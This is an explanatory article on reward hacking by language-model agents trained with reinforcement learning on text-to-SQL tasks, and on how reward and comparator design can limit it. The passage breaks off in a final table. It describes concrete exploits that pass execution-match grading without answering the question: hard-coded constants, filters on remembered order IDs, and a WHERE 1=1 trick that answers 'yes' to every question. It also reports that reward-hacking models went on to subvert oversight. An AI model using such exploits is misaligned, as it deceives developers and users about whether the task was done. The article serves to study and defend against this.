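# Reward hacking by language-model agents that work on structured data, and defences in action and feedback design

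## How agents query databases and are scored by running the query

Companies and public bodies keep most of their records in databases. Getting an answer from a database requires a query in a formal language, which most people with questions don't know. Large language models can write the query from a question in plain English, a task called text-to-SQL when the language is SQL. An *agent* built on such a model explores the database, tries queries, and reads the results before committing to an answer. Developers train these agents by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a question several times, a program scores the attempts, and an update to the model makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The program usually scores an attempt by running the agent's query and checking the result.

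That check requires few resources and no human judgment, but wrong queries can still pass it. An agent is *reward hacking* when it earns a high reward in a way that fails the task the reward was meant to measure. Developers can respond by restricting the agent's actions or by changing its feedback and rewards.

### Tables, graphs and queries

A relational database keeps its data in tables with named columns, and its *schema* lists the tables, the columns and their types. Here is a very small shop, with one table called `orders`:

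| order_id | customer | category |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana | grocery |
| 2 | Ben | grocery |
| 3 | Ana | clothing |
| 4 | Chloe | grocery |
| 5 | Dev | toys |

Somebody asks, "How many distinct customers bought groceries?" The answer is three: Ana, Ben and Chloe. In SQL, the standard language for tables, this query computes it:

```sql
SELECT COUNT(DISTINCT customer) FROM orders WHERE category = 'grocery';
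```

The `WHERE` part keeps the grocery rows, and `COUNT(DISTINCT customer)` counts each name among them once. This will be the *reference query*, meaning the query (written by a person or a program) whose result counts as the correct answer. Now suppose an agent writes this instead:

```sql
SELECT COUNT(*) FROM orders WHERE category = 'grocery';
```

This query counts orders, which is wrong, but it returns 3 on this table because each grocery buyer happens to have placed exactly one grocery order. If Ana places another grocery order, adding a sixth row, the reference query still returns 3 but the wrong one returns 4.

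A knowledge graph stores the same facts as things and the links between them: Ana is a node, order 1 is a node, and a link labelled "placed" runs from her to it. SPARQL is a query language for graphs made of three-part statements (subject, relation, object). A SPARQL query gives a pattern of statements with some blanks, and the database finds every way to fill them:

```sparql
SELECT (COUNT(DISTINCT ?c) AS ?n)
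WHERE { ?c :placed ?o . ?o :category :grocery . }
```

Cypher serves graphs whose nodes and links carry properties of their own, and its patterns look like little drawings of the graph:

```cypher
MATCH (c:Customer)-[:PLACED]->(o:Order {category: 'grocery'})
RETURN count(DISTINCT c)
```

Delete `DISTINCT` from either of these and the query counts one match per order, so the bug carries over to graphs unchanged.

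### One episode

An *episode* is a single attempt at a single question, from the first look at the schema to the final query. For example, the agent in *Single-Database Rewards Are Hackable* (Rai, Singh and Aggarwal, 2026) gets a question about a retail database, along with the schema, a glossary of business terms and one tool, `run_sql`, which runs a query in read-only mode and returns the rows. The agent has up to five steps and must finish with a short sentence and a final query. The prompt includes instructions to compute the answer from the tables and not to hard-code values.

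In an episode on the little shop's database, the agent could first run `SELECT DISTINCT category FROM orders` to find out how the shop spells its categories, and get back grocery, clothing and toys. (A guess at `'Groceries'` would have returned a count of 0 and no error message.) Next it lists the grocery orders and sees three rows. Then it runs the `COUNT(*)` query, gets 3, notes that this matches the three rows, and submits. The agent's check could not reveal the mistake in its query, because the mistake doesn't show on the five rows in this database.

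*Execution feedback* is whatever the database returns when a query runs, whether rows, an error or nothing. The survey *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) models the agent as choosing actions based on observations that show only part of the world's state. This fits databases well because the agent sees only the schema and the rows it asked for, while a real table may hold millions more.

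Exploration does help. In *SkyRL-SQL*, Liu, Hegde and colleagues (2025) copied human analysts, who explore an unfamiliar database before they trust a query. With roughly 600 training examples, they improved a model's accuracy by up to 9.2% on five versions of Spider, a public benchmark of questions over many databases. Their early work concentrated on getting queries to run without errors, which the order-counting query already does.

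### The execution-match reward

Let $x$ be the question, $y$ the agent's final query, $y^*$ the reference query and $D_0$ the database that the agent explored. Write $\mathrm{exec}(y, D)$ for the rows that $y$ returns on a database $D$. The *execution-match* reward is

$$
\tilde r(x,y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \mathrm{exec}(y, D_0) \equiv \mathrm{exec}(y^*, D_0),\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}
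$$

*Progress-SQL* (2026) describes this all-or-nothing reward as standard. It adds that some researchers give partial credit when columns and cells partly match, because a score of 1 or 0 gives a model little to learn from.

The sign $\equiv$ stands for a piece of code, the *comparator*, which decides whether two results are equal. The comparator that Rai and colleagues use counts duplicate rows, considers row order only if the reference query sorts its output, ignores column order, and rounds decimals to four places. Other comparators ignore duplicates, and the choice of comparator affects which wrong queries pass.

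Why compare results at all, when the grader could compare the text of the two queries? Because one question has many correct queries. An agent could first build a list of distinct grocery customers and then count its rows, and a text comparison would mark that down for no good reason. Running both queries avoids the problem, at a price. What the shop's owner wants is a query that is right next month too, which is a much stronger condition:

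$$
r^*(x,y) = 1 \iff \mathrm{exec}(y, D) \equiv \mathrm{exec}(y^*, D) \ \text{ for every permissible } D,
$$

where "permissible" covers any contents that the schema and the shop's business rules allow. (This takes for granted that the reference query is itself right, which isn't always so.) Execution match tests the condition on one database out of all of these. The order-counting query has $\tilde r = 1$ and $r^* = 0$, which makes it a *lucky query*: a wrong query whose result happens to match the reference on the database used for scoring.

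Rai and colleagues gave their agent a toy database for a shop and asked how many distinct customers bought a grocery product in 2025. The agent's query counted distinct orders instead. Every buyer in the database had placed one order, so both counts were 10 and the query earned full reward. In a resampled copy of the data, two customers had placed five orders between them, and the query returned 15 when the correct answer was 12.

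### What training does with the score

A common way to turn such scores into a better model is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which Zhihong Shao and colleagues introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The older method, PPO, needs a second network, typically about as large as the model itself, to predict how well an attempt should score; an attempt then counts as good if it beats the prediction. GRPO drops the second network. It samples a group of $G$ attempts at the same question, scores them all, and uses the group's own average as the yardstick. Attempt $i$ with reward $r_i$ gets the *advantage*

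$$
\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.
$$

With a reward that arrives only at the end, every token (word or word fragment) that the model wrote in attempt $i$ gets this same advantage. In an agent's episode that takes in the trial queries along with the final one. For each token, let $\rho$ be its probability under the model being updated, divided by its probability under the model that produced the attempt. Training then maximises the average over tokens of

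$$
\min\big(\rho\,\hat A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A_i\big),
$$

minus a penalty for drifting too far from a fixed reference copy of the model. A positive advantage pushes a token's probability up and a negative one pushes it down. The clipping removes the incentive to move very far in one update.

With rewards of 1 and 0 the advantage takes a simple form. If a share $p$ of the group earns the reward, the mean is $p$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so that

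$$
\hat A_{\text{paid}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}, \qquad \hat A_{\text{unpaid}} = -\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}.
$$

Suppose an agent makes six attempts at the grocery question. Two correctly count distinct customers, one counts orders but happens to return the right answer, and three return wrong answers. The first three each earn a reward of 1, so $p = 1/2$ and each gets an advantage of $+1$. Training therefore reinforces the query that counts orders as strongly as the two correct ones.

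If the model can't really do a question and succeeds only once in six attempts, by luck, then $p = 1/6$ and the lucky attempt gets an advantage of $\sqrt 5 \approx 2.24$, more than double that in the previous example. GRPO gives the largest advantages to rare successes, but on hard questions those are the successes to trust least. If all six attempts fail, or all six succeed, the standard deviation is zero. Implementations put a small floor under the denominator, as in *OR Else* (2026), so every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the question. A lucky query can therefore be the only thing the model learns from a hard question.

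There is some evidence that this happens. Rai and colleagues picked 36 hard training questions on which 89% of the starting model's passes were lucky, and trained the model on them with plain execution match. The share of attempts that passed by luck rose from 58.8% over the first ten steps to 72.9% over the last ten. In their main run, on 445 mostly easier questions, the same share fell from 10.4% to 7.5%. Each result comes from a single run on a small model (3.35 billion parameters), so the exact figures are not very reliable, but the direction is what one would expect from the formula.

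### Retrying without training

Feedback can also change how a model behaves without changing its weights. In a *retry loop*, the model writes a query, reads the execution feedback and revises the query, repeating this until a stopping rule is met or the budget runs out. Zhang and colleagues trace the pattern to ReAct, a prompting method that uses a few worked examples to get the model to alternate between thinking, acting and observing.

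Training changes the model, so a trick that earned reward on one question can reappear on thousands of others, long after scoring has stopped. In a retry loop, feedback changes only the next query, and anything the model learns is lost when the conversation ends unless someone stores it.

The signal in live use is usually different as well, because execution match needs a reference query, and a user who had one would not need the agent. A live loop therefore relies on weaker signs: the query ran, it returned some rows, the number looks plausible. If the loop stops at the first query that runs and returns a non-zero count, it is searching for any query that does so. An agent that began with `'Groceries'` and got 0 would rightly be sent back to try again, but one that counted orders would get 3 and wrongly stop.

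Selection alone can produce reward hacking, without any training. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) summarises a result by Khalaf and colleagues on methods that steer a fixed model toward high proxy scores while it is in use. As the steering gets stronger, true quality first rises and then falls. A retry loop over a database isn't quite the same procedure, but it shares the relevant feature of searching repeatedly against an imperfect check.

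In practice the two often come nested. The SkyRL-SQL agent revises its queries within each episode, and reinforcement learning then adjusts how it revises.

### Accidents and exploits

Yang and colleagues retell the textbook case of reward hacking, in which the designers of a boat-racing game rewarded the agent for collecting items as well as for winning. The agent circled a small area, picking up the same items repeatedly, and never finished the race. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) describe the general problem using two functions, the true objective $r^*$ and a proxy $\tilde r$ that stands in for it during training. Reward hacking occurs when optimisation moves probability toward outputs that maximise $\tilde r$ while $r^*$ gets worse. They also warn against assuming that a reward is safe because a program computes it, since such checks are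 objective but narrow. For a database agent, $\tilde r$ is the match on $D_0$ and $r^*$ is the match on every database the shop might come to have.

Two rather different things fit under that definition. Counting orders is an *accident*. The agent misread the question, or didn't think of repeat customers, and it would have written the same query had nobody been scoring it. Compare

```sql
SELECT 3;
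```

An agent that has already seen the three grocery rows can submit this query and earn full reward. The query is a *hard-coded answer*, and it is an *exploit* because it succeeds only through the way it is scored. Nobody who wanted to know about grocery customers would write it. We can tell an exploit from a genuine attempt by asking whether the query would make sense as an attempt at the question if there were no grader, which doesn't require knowing what the model intended.

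The two problems need different fixes. A larger, messier table will tend to expose the order-counting bug, since some customer will have ordered twice. It won't expose a hard-coded answer such as `SELECT 3` (or `SELECT 30412`), because the agent can read the right number off a table of any size.

GRPO treats both queries the same. Each gets a reward of 1 and the same positive advantage, so training reinforces both. Whether either habit then spreads depends on how much reward the model's other attempts earn. Rai and colleagues tested this with a planted exploit. They added a table of saved reports that held the correct answers to half of the questions, and taught the model to look at it occasionally. Under plain execution match, the share of attempts that used the table fell during training from 10.4% to 1.7%, because those attempts earned 0.65 on average and other attempts earned 0.88. The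 exploit would presumably have done better on questions that the model couldn't solve. They also read 48 wrong answers from their ordinary models, 18 of them lucky, and found no exploits. The lucky ones came from ordinary mistakes, such as an unnecessary filter or an order date in place of a payment date. A small model may not be very good at finding exploits after 60 training steps, so this is weak evidence about larger models trained for longer.

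The worst outcome so far is a wrong number in a report, but reward hacking may also lead to wider misbehaviour. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, recount a finding by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) that models which learned to hack rewards in training went on to cooperate with malicious actors and to try to subvert oversight. They replicated the spread to wider misbehaviour in a 70-billion-parameter model that they trained with GRPO. Both experiments used coding tasks and involved exploits rather than accidents, so neither tested whether the result holds for database agents.

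## How a wrong query earns full reward

A developer can test a reward before training on it by scoring queries already known to be right or wrong and counting the reward's mistakes. Rai and colleagues tested the execution-match reward this way, using 1,302 questions about small synthetic shop databases, each with eight tables and 50 customers. They scored 2,847 correct queries, 1,814 buggy ones and 2,839 hacks. Each buggy query is a reference query with one of 13 realistic mistakes, such as a missing filter. The hacks don't attempt to answer the question.

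| Comparator | Buggy queries earning full reward | Hacks earning full reward | Correct queries rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set (ignores duplicate rows) | 37.5% | 54.1% | 0% |
| Strict (counts duplicate rows) | 29.5% | 54.1% | 0% |

A separate program had to reproduce each reference answer before a question entered the test, so wrong reference queries do not affect these numbers. They can matter in training, because a mislabelled example reverses the training signal, according to Thinking Machines' *Putting Task Expertise into RL Achieves State-of-the-Art Performance on Text-to-SQL*. The researchers wrote the tested queries themselves, so the percentages measure what the scorer accepts, not how often an agent would submit such queries.

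### Bugs that the data hide

The agent that counted grocery orders instead of grocery customers earned full reward because no customer had ordered groceries twice, so the two counts were equal. Rai and colleagues tested 134 queries with this mistake, and 24.6% earned full reward under the strict comparator.

Joins produce a similar bug. Suppose the shop adds a table called `payments`, with one row per payment, and the owner asks how many grocery orders have received a payment. An agent submits this:

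```sql
SELECT COUNT(*)
FROM orders o JOIN payments p ON p.order_id = o.order_id
WHERE o.category = 'grocery';
```

The join produces one row per payment, but the question was about orders. If each of the three grocery orders has one payment, the query returns 3, which is right. If Ben pays for order 2 in two instalments, the join lists his order twice and the query returns 4. Counting distinct order numbers would have avoided the problem.

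Or suppose the `orders` table gains a `status` column, and the shop doesn't count cancelled orders. A query that omits `status <> 'cancelled'` still returns the right answer as long as no grocery order has been cancelled.

Each of these queries gives the right answer on any database that lacks a particular kind of row: a repeat order, an instalment, a cancellation. One would expect the bug to earn reward more often the rarer that kind of row is, and the results by type of mistake look roughly like that (all under the strict comparator):

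| Mistake | Queries tested | Earned full reward |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving out corrections to invoices | 75 | 69.3% |
| Leaving out refunds | 77 | 54.5% |
| No filter on order status | 348 | 39.7% |
| Join that multiplies rows | 208 | 30.3% |
| Missing `DISTINCT` | 203 | 28.6% |
| Counting orders instead of customers | 134 | 24.6% |
| Averaging over items instead of orders | 77 | 2.6% |

A short calculation gives an idea of how much a larger table helps. Say a question concerns $n$ customers, and each has an independent probability $p$ of having ordered twice. The order-counting bug stays hidden only if none of them did, which has probability

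$$
(1-p)^n .
$$

With $p = 0.1$, that is 35% for ten customers and about 0.003% for a hundred. Rai and colleagues measured the effect by building their shops in different sizes. On one database, 29.2% of buggy queries passed the check with 50 customers, 0.8% with 500, and 0.24% with 5,000.

However, the $n$ in the formula is the number of customers the question is about, not the number in the database. A question about toy sales in one town in one year may concern six people in a database of a million. Real questions are often this narrow, so a large database does not guarantee a large $n$.

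Lucky passes are also common on public benchmarks. Zhong and colleagues built a *test suite* for Spider, which is a set of additional databases on which to run the same queries. Rai and colleagues used it to regrade the output of eight published systems. Of the answers that matched on the original database, between 8.1% and 14.9% failed on at least one of the others. These are upper bounds, because some of the failures come from ties or from ambiguous reference queries. (For the small models that Rai and colleagues trained, the range was 18% to 28%.)

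Lucky matches aren't evenly spread across systems, so they can change which one looks better. Claude, a general-purpose model, matched on 80.6% of questions and the specialised system Graphix on 79.9%. When a query had to match on every database in the test suite, Claude dropped to 68.6% and Graphix only to 73.4%. These outputs come from work Ascoli and colleagues published in 2025, so newer models may well do better.

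### What the comparator ignores

Now suppose the owner asks which customers bought groceries. The reference query is

```sql
SELECT DISTINCT customer FROM orders WHERE category = 'grocery';
```

If an agent leaves out `DISTINCT`, its query lists Ana twice once she places a second grocery order. A strict comparator then rejects the query. A set comparator removes duplicates before comparing, so the agent's result and the correct result both become Ana, Ben and Chloe, and the bug goes undetected no matter how much data the shop collects.

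In the audit, all 203 queries with a missing `DISTINCT` earned full reward under the set comparator. Every other type of bug earned full reward equally often under both comparators, so the missing `DISTINCT` accounts for the whole gap between 37.5% and 29.5%. According to Rai and colleagues, BIRD, another widely used text-to-SQL benchmark, and the SkyRL-SQL reward both use this style of set comparison. When Liu and colleagues released SkyRL-SQL, they argued that a simple reward is enough, since their model beat one trained with complicated partial rewards. Even if they are right, a simple reward can also use a strict comparator.

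What does training do with a mistake that never affects the score? Muraleedharan Nair, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Blindness*, give a formal answer. For a reward $R$ and a type of error $e$, they define the reward's sensitivity to the error as

$$
\mathrm{RES}(R,e) = \big|\,\mathbb{E}[R \mid e \text{ present}] - \mathbb{E}[R \mid e \text{ absent}]\,\big| .
$$

If the score's sensitivity to an error is zero, queries with the error get the same advantage on average as queries without it, so the expected update does not directly encourage or discourage the error. The error's frequency can still drift by chance, or because the error tends to occur with something that does affect the score. If the sensitivity is above zero, the error should disappear at a rate roughly proportional to it.

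In a simulation of GRPO with no language model, the agent was represented by two probabilities, one of getting a filter wrong (initially 30%) and one of getting a join wrong (initially 20%). When join errors never changed the result, their rate was still 20% after 2,000 updates, while the filter error rate had fallen to 0.4%. When 30% of join errors changed the result, their rate fell to 5.4% after 500 updates. The second case is close to some of the lucky bugs in the audit, such as leaving out invoice corrections, which changed the result on 31% of questions. Training on execution match should reduce a bug like that, but slowly. The simulation treats mistakes as independent, which real ones aren't, so it is a rough guide at best.

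Chen, Gan and colleagues (2026) tried both kinds of comparator on real models in *DualSQL*. They found three faults in the usual execution match: it ignores duplicate rows, it ignores row order even when the question asks for a sorted list, and it rejects correct answers whose columns come in a different order. Their replacement, *robust execution match*, checks row order only when the reference query contains `ORDER BY`. Otherwise it searches for the pairing of rows and columns that makes the two results agree best, and accepts the query only if they match exactly. Because this search can take a lot of computation, for results with more than four columns it lines up the rows using only the one or two columns with the most distinct values.

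They trained 8-billion-parameter models with each comparator and tested them on BIRD:

| Comparator used in training | Score by usual match | Score by robust match |
|---|---|---|
| Usual | 69.2% | 63.7% |
| Robust | 69.6% | 66.7% |

The models score about equally on the usual match. On the robust match, the model trained with it leads by three points, but a model should be expected to do better on the measure it was trained on. The error analysis is better evidence. As the theory predicts, the model trained with the usual match struggled with questions that need `DISTINCT` or `ORDER BY`, which are the cases its reward could not distinguish. Rai and colleagues found that changing the random seed could shift comparisons between rewards by several points, so the size of the gap is less certain than its direction.

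The usual match also rejects correct answers. On Spider, the 4-billion-parameter DualSQL model scores 81.9% by the usual match and 85.3% by the robust one, so the correct answers that the usual match rejected there, because of differences such as column order, probably outnumbered the wrong ones it accepted.

Accepting columns in any order can also let a wrong query pass. Suppose the owner asks for the number of grocery orders and the number of clothing orders, and the correct result is one row, (3, 1). A query that mixes up the two categories returns (1, 3), and a comparator that ignores column order will accept it. Rai and colleagues use such a comparator. Chen and colleagues pair columns by name first, which helps if the two queries gave their columns the same names. They acknowledge that their comparator is still a stand-in for a real test of equivalence.

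### Constants and remembered rows

The crudest hack, `SELECT 3`, extends to lists:

```sql
SELECT 'Ana' AS customer UNION ALL SELECT 'Ben' UNION ALL SELECT 'Chloe';
```

The agent can only copy rows it has seen. The query tool in DualSQL shows at most ten rows at a time, so copying a long list would take many calls, while copying a count or an average takes only one.

A second kind of hard-coded answer is harder to spot:

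```sql
SELECT COUNT(DISTINCT customer) FROM orders WHERE order_id IN (1, 2, 4);
```

This query reads the right table, counts the right column and uses `DISTINCT`, but its filter is a hard-coded list of order numbers that the agent got by looking up which orders were for groceries. If Dev buys groceries tomorrow, the correct answer becomes 4 and this query still returns 3. A ban on constants in the output would not catch it, and a ban on constants in filters would also forbid `category = 'grocery'`. Like Rai and colleagues, Chen and colleagues advise their agent in its prompt to avoid hard-coded values, but execution match does not enforce this advice.

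The hacks in the audit were 1,302 constant answers, 235 queries that filter on remembered identifiers, and 1,302 queries that return no rows. Every constant answer and every remembered identifier earned full reward. No empty result did. Hence

$$
\frac{1302 + 235 + 0}{2839} = 54.1\% .
$$

On this set of questions, a hack that copied the answer always succeeded and one that returned nothing always failed. The 54.1% therefore depends entirely on the mix of hacks and is not the chance that a given hack succeeds. Without the empty queries it would be 100%, and without the remembered identifiers it would be exactly 50%.

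Even the failure of the empty queries owes something to the choice of questions. Rai and colleagues had discarded every question whose answer was empty, missing or a single zero. Had they kept a question like "Which customers bought garden furniture?", to which the little shop's answer is an empty list, any query that returned no rows would have matched. (A live retry loop has the opposite weakness if it settles for any non-empty result.)

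Copied answers also passed on a bigger database. On a shop database with 150 customers, three times the original size, only 7.8% of the buggy queries passed, but every query that returned a constant answer or used a remembered identifier still did. To catch these queries, the scorer has to run them on data that the agent hasn't seen.

### Rewards for the form of a query

Some developers add smaller rewards for a query's form. *Progress-SQL* lists rewards for overlap with the reference query, both in the tables and columns mentioned and in pairs of adjacent tokens, for valid syntax, and for using required tags around the model's reasoning. The overlap measure is usually Jaccard similarity, the number of shared elements divided by the number of distinct elements in the two sets combined.

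Take the original question about the number of grocery customers, and compare two attempts with the reference query:

```sql
-- wrong: counts orders
SELECT COUNT(customer) FROM orders WHERE category = 'grocery';

-- correct
SELECT COUNT(*) FROM (SELECT DISTINCT customer FROM orders WHERE category = 'grocery');
```

Both queries mention the same table and columns as the reference query, so both score 1 on that measure. If each word, bracket and symbol counts as a token, the wrong query shares 9 token pairs with the reference out of 12 in total, which gives 0.75. The correct query also shares 9, but out of 18, which gives 0.5. The reward for form therefore favours the wrong query. Muraleedharan Nair and colleagues similarly observe that a right and a wrong join condition may differ by only a few tokens.

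Partial credit can reward wrong queries even when it is based on results. Rai and colleagues tried partial-credit versions of their reward on the buggy queries, and the average reward rose from 0.30 to about 0.65. They decided not to train with those versions. Chen and colleagues reward form, but only slightly. A well-formed attempt with a wrong query earns 0.1 and a correct query earns at least 1 (before a penalty for excessive length), so an agent gains little by perfecting its formatting and giving up on the question.

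*AgentTune* (Lyngkhoi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) presents a public library for training agents that use tools, with 26 ready-made reward functions, some of them for SQL. Rai and colleagues used it for their own training and found that its SQL reward had a more serious problem, an exploit on yes/no questions.

An honest agent asked "Has anybody bought toys?" would search for toy orders, find Dev's, and answer yes. The exploit is to add `WHERE 1 = 1`, a condition that is true for every row, to a query and then answer "yes" to every question. When the correct answer was yes, this earned the same reward as an honest query. The reward function evidently checked the final answer and the form of the query but didn't compare the query's result to anything.

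The test had 360 questions, 314 with the answer yes and 46 with the answer no. Honest SQL scored 3.10 on all of them. The exploit scored 3.10 on the yes questions and −2.0 on the no questions, for an average of

$$
\frac{314 \times 3.10 + 46 \times (-2.0)}{360} = \frac{973.4 - 92}{360} \approx 2.45 .
$$

An agent that always gets the answer right does better by being honest, but few agents are always right. Suppose that an honest attempt also scores −2.0 when its answer is wrong, and let $a$ be the share of questions that the agent gets right. Honest work then earns $3.10a - 2.0(1-a) = 5.10a - 2.0$ on average, so an agent would earn less than the exploit's average of 2.45 if its accuracy were below 87%. This threshold is also the share of questions whose answer is yes, because the exploit answers yes every time and is right exactly that often. If half of the answers had been no, the exploit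 would have averaged only 0.55.

Rai and colleagues reported the exploit with a fix, which the maintainers merged. The exploit now scores 2.20. When users turn on an optional term that compares results, the exploit scores 1.20 and honest SQL scores 5.10, so most of the protection comes from this optional check. The fix also repaired a second bug that had made the reward function treat every tool result as having no rows.

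Lyngkhoi and colleagues disclose another defect in one of the library's default reward configurations, which gives the same score to a well-formed tool call, a malformed one and no tool call. Equal scores provide no training signal under GRPO, so that configuration can't train an agent to call its tools properly. The library includes defences against reward hacking, but they mostly concern language models that act as judges, for example by varying the judge's prompt, and the SQL exploit didn't depend on a judge.

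### What trained agents actually did

None of this establishes that agents seek out these holes. Rai and colleagues read 48 wrong attempts by their own small models, found no hacks, and sorted the mistakes by type. The attempts came in equal numbers from a model trained only on worked examples and from two that had then been trained with reinforcement learning. The most common mistake was using the order date where the question called for the payment date, with 11 cases, 4 of them lucky.

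Some mistakes earned full reward far more often than others. Of the 48 attempts, 13 added an unnecessary status filter, left out invoice corrections, or counted rows instead of adding up quantities, and 11 of those 13 earned full reward. Another 16 searched for a value that didn't exist, searched the wrong columns, averaged over the wrong unit, or produced a query that wouldn't run, and none of those earned any reward. Execution match is good at catching the second group of mistakes, so those that survive training on it are likely to resemble the first group.

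A copied answer matches on the original database and fails on altered data, so it would have turned up among the 18 lucky attempts. None did, but at the 95% confidence level, copied answers could still make up as much as about 15% of lucky attempts. An experiment by Rai and colleagues offers a little more reassurance. They planted a table of saved answers in the database, and before they taught the model to use it, the model didn't read the table once in 360 attempts.

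## Rewards for intermediate steps and how agents collect them without answering

Under execution match, an agent that gets one filter wrong and an agent that writes nonsense both earn 0. This is hard on small models early in training, because they rarely get a query completely right. Suppose a model answers a question correctly with probability $q$, and training samples $G$ attempts at it. All of them fail with probability

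$$
(1-q)^G ,
$$

and GRPO then learns nothing from the question. At $q = 5\%$, this happens 74% of the time with six attempts and 44% of the time with sixteen.

Groups of attempts that provide no training signal are common. When Rai and colleagues replayed the rewards from one of their training runs, they found that plain execution match would have produced a non-zero advantage in only 26 of 240 groups. At least 84% of all attempts passed, so most of the other groups probably contained only passing attempts, and giving credit for near misses doesn't help with those.

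*Partial credit* is a score for a final query that is wrong but close. A *step reward* is given for an intermediate action, such as inspecting a table, before the agent gives any answer. When every attempt fails, either one helps by giving GRPO some differences in reward to learn from, but it also lets an agent earn reward without answering correctly.

### Partial credit for wrong queries

*Reasoning-SQL* (Pourreza, Talaei and colleagues, 2025) adds up six rewards. An attempt earns 3 points if its query returns the same result as the reference query. If it doesn't, a second language model compares the two queries and can award up to 2 points. The attempt can also earn up to 1 point each for running without error, using the same tables and columns as the reference query, sharing pairs of adjacent tokens with it, and putting the reasoning and the answer inside the required tags. The researchers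 chose the weights so that no wrong query could outscore a correct one.

They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on BIRD with different combinations of rewards. Rewarding only the match gave 62.3% accuracy on the development questions. Adding the reward for running brought this to 62.8%, table and column overlap to 63.1%, token pairs to 63.8%, and the judge to 64.0%. The total gain was 1.7 points, or about 26 of 1,534 questions. Each reward also raised the quantity it measured, sometimes by much more than it raised accuracy. Rewarding token overlap raised it by 3.9 points but raised accuracy by less than one.

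*Think2SQL* (Papicchio, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) compares the cells a query returns with those in the reference result. *Cell precision* is the share of returned cells that belong in the reference result, and *cell recall* is the share of the reference result's cells that the query returned. A third measure compares the number of rows. A query that returns the right column plus an unwanted one has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, so it earns partial credit. In the version that worked best for small models, a query that doesn't run earns 0, a well-formatted reply whose query runs but returns almost nothing useful earns 0.1, and anything better earns its score.

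The 14-billion-parameter model did worse with this version than with a reward for the match alone. Papicchio and colleagues suggest that a more capable model may exploit the guaranteed 0.1, but they did not report checking the model's queries for this.

*SQL-ASTRA* (2026) compares whole columns. An exact match earns 1. Otherwise, let $m$ be the number of columns in the reference result whose set of values also appears as a column in the agent's result, and let $c_{\text{ref}}$ and $c_{\text{agent}}$ be the numbers of columns in the two results. The query earns

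$$
0.8 \times \frac{m^2}{c_{\text{ref}} \times c_{\text{agent}}} .
$$

Suppose the shop's owner asks for the order number and customer of each grocery order. The right rows are (1, Ana), (2, Ben) and (4, Chloe). A query with a broken join returns (1, Ben), (2, Chloe) and (4, Ana). Every row is wrong, but both columns contain the right values, so the query earns 0.8. The factor of 0.8 ensures that a scrambled result like this earns less than a correct one. If the correct result and the query's result are each a single number, the formula adds nothing to execution match, because the numbers can't partly match. A query that returns the right number plus an unwanted column earns 0.4.

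Here is how much partial credit helped on BIRD's development questions:

| Experiment | Parameters | Match only | With partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pourreza and colleagues | 7 billion | 62.3% | 64.0% |
| Papicchio and colleagues | 4 billion | 54.5% | 59.6% |
| *SQL-ASTRA*, one query per attempt | 7 billion | 58.5% | 59.4% |
| *SQL-ASTRA*, several queries per attempt | 7 billion | 61.1% | 62.5% |

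Partial credit gives the higher percentage in every comparison, although the smaller gaps could be due to the choice of random seed. Each query was run on only one database, so incorrect queries that happened to return the right result count as successes in both columns.

### How GRPO magnifies small rewards

GRPO can give a side reward as much influence on training as the reward for a correct answer, even if the side reward is only a tenth the size, because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

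Suppose six attempts all end in wrong answers. Five of them earn 0.05 in step rewards, and the sixth earns 0.25 because it inspected more tables. Its advantage is

$$
\frac{0.25 - 0.083}{0.0745} \approx 2.24 ,
$$

which is exactly what one correct answer among five failures would get under execution match. On questions that the model can't answer, training therefore reinforces whatever the side rewards measure, at full strength. This may be what the designer wants, since a model that learns to inspect tables may later learn to use what it finds. It may also never get past inspecting tables.

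Side rewards also determine how attempts rank when every attempt passes. In the earlier example of counting grocery customers, one attempt used `COUNT(customer)`, which counts orders and returned 3 by luck, and the other correctly counted a list of distinct customers. Under the weights that Pourreza and colleagues chose, each attempt earns 3 points for matching and 1 each for running, for using the right table and columns, and for its tags. The wrong query gets another 0.75 for shared token pairs and the correct one gets 0.5, so the totals are 6.75 and 6.5. If these two attempts formed a group, the wrong query would have an advantage of +1 and the correct one −1. With execution match alone, both advantages would be 0. The weights were supposed to keep wrong queries below correct ones, but they can only do this for wrong queries that fail to match.

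Partial credit can also weaken the signal against bugs when the group does contain a correct query. In the audit by Rai and colleagues, buggy queries averaged about 0.65 with partial credit. About 30% of them matched and would have earned full reward anyway, so the rest must have averaged about 0.5. Now take a group with one correct query, four buggy queries and one query that doesn't run:

| Attempt | Advantage with match only | Advantage with partial credit of 0.5 |
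|---|---|---|
| Correct query | +2.24 | +1.73 |
| Each buggy query | −0.45 | 0 |
| Query that doesn't run | −0.45 | −1.73 |

With partial credit, training no longer discourages the buggy queries, and if they earned slightly more than 0.5, training would encourage them.

One remedy is to divide by the spread of rewards across a whole training batch, so that a small difference within one group stays small. Papicchio and colleagues also tried this, and they settled on it for their 8- and 14-billion-parameter models, together with a reward for matching and a small one for format.

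### An agent with rewards for exploring

*SQLEnv* is a public prototype for training small models to explore databases, with an informal online write-up. The agent starts with a question and a list of table names. It has 15 steps, in which it can describe a table, sample its rows, run a query or give an answer. The rewards are:

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| An action runs without error | +0.02 |
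| An action reveals something new | +0.01 |
| An action repeats an earlier one | −0.03 |
| Any step | −0.02 |
| A query's result is closer to the reference result than the previous one, or further from it | The change in closeness, between −0.10 and +0.15 |
| Correct answer | +1.0 |
| Wrong answer | 0 |

During training, the agent's reward depends on how close its result is to a reference result that it never sees. Closeness depends on the number of rows, the overlap in values, and how near any numbers are.

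In one example from the write-up, the agent describes two tables for 0.015 each, runs a query that gets the right rows for 0.15, and answers correctly for 1.0, which makes 1.18. (By the list above, describing a new table should earn 0.01, so the list isn't exact.) These are the average results:

| Policy | Accuracy | Average reward | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
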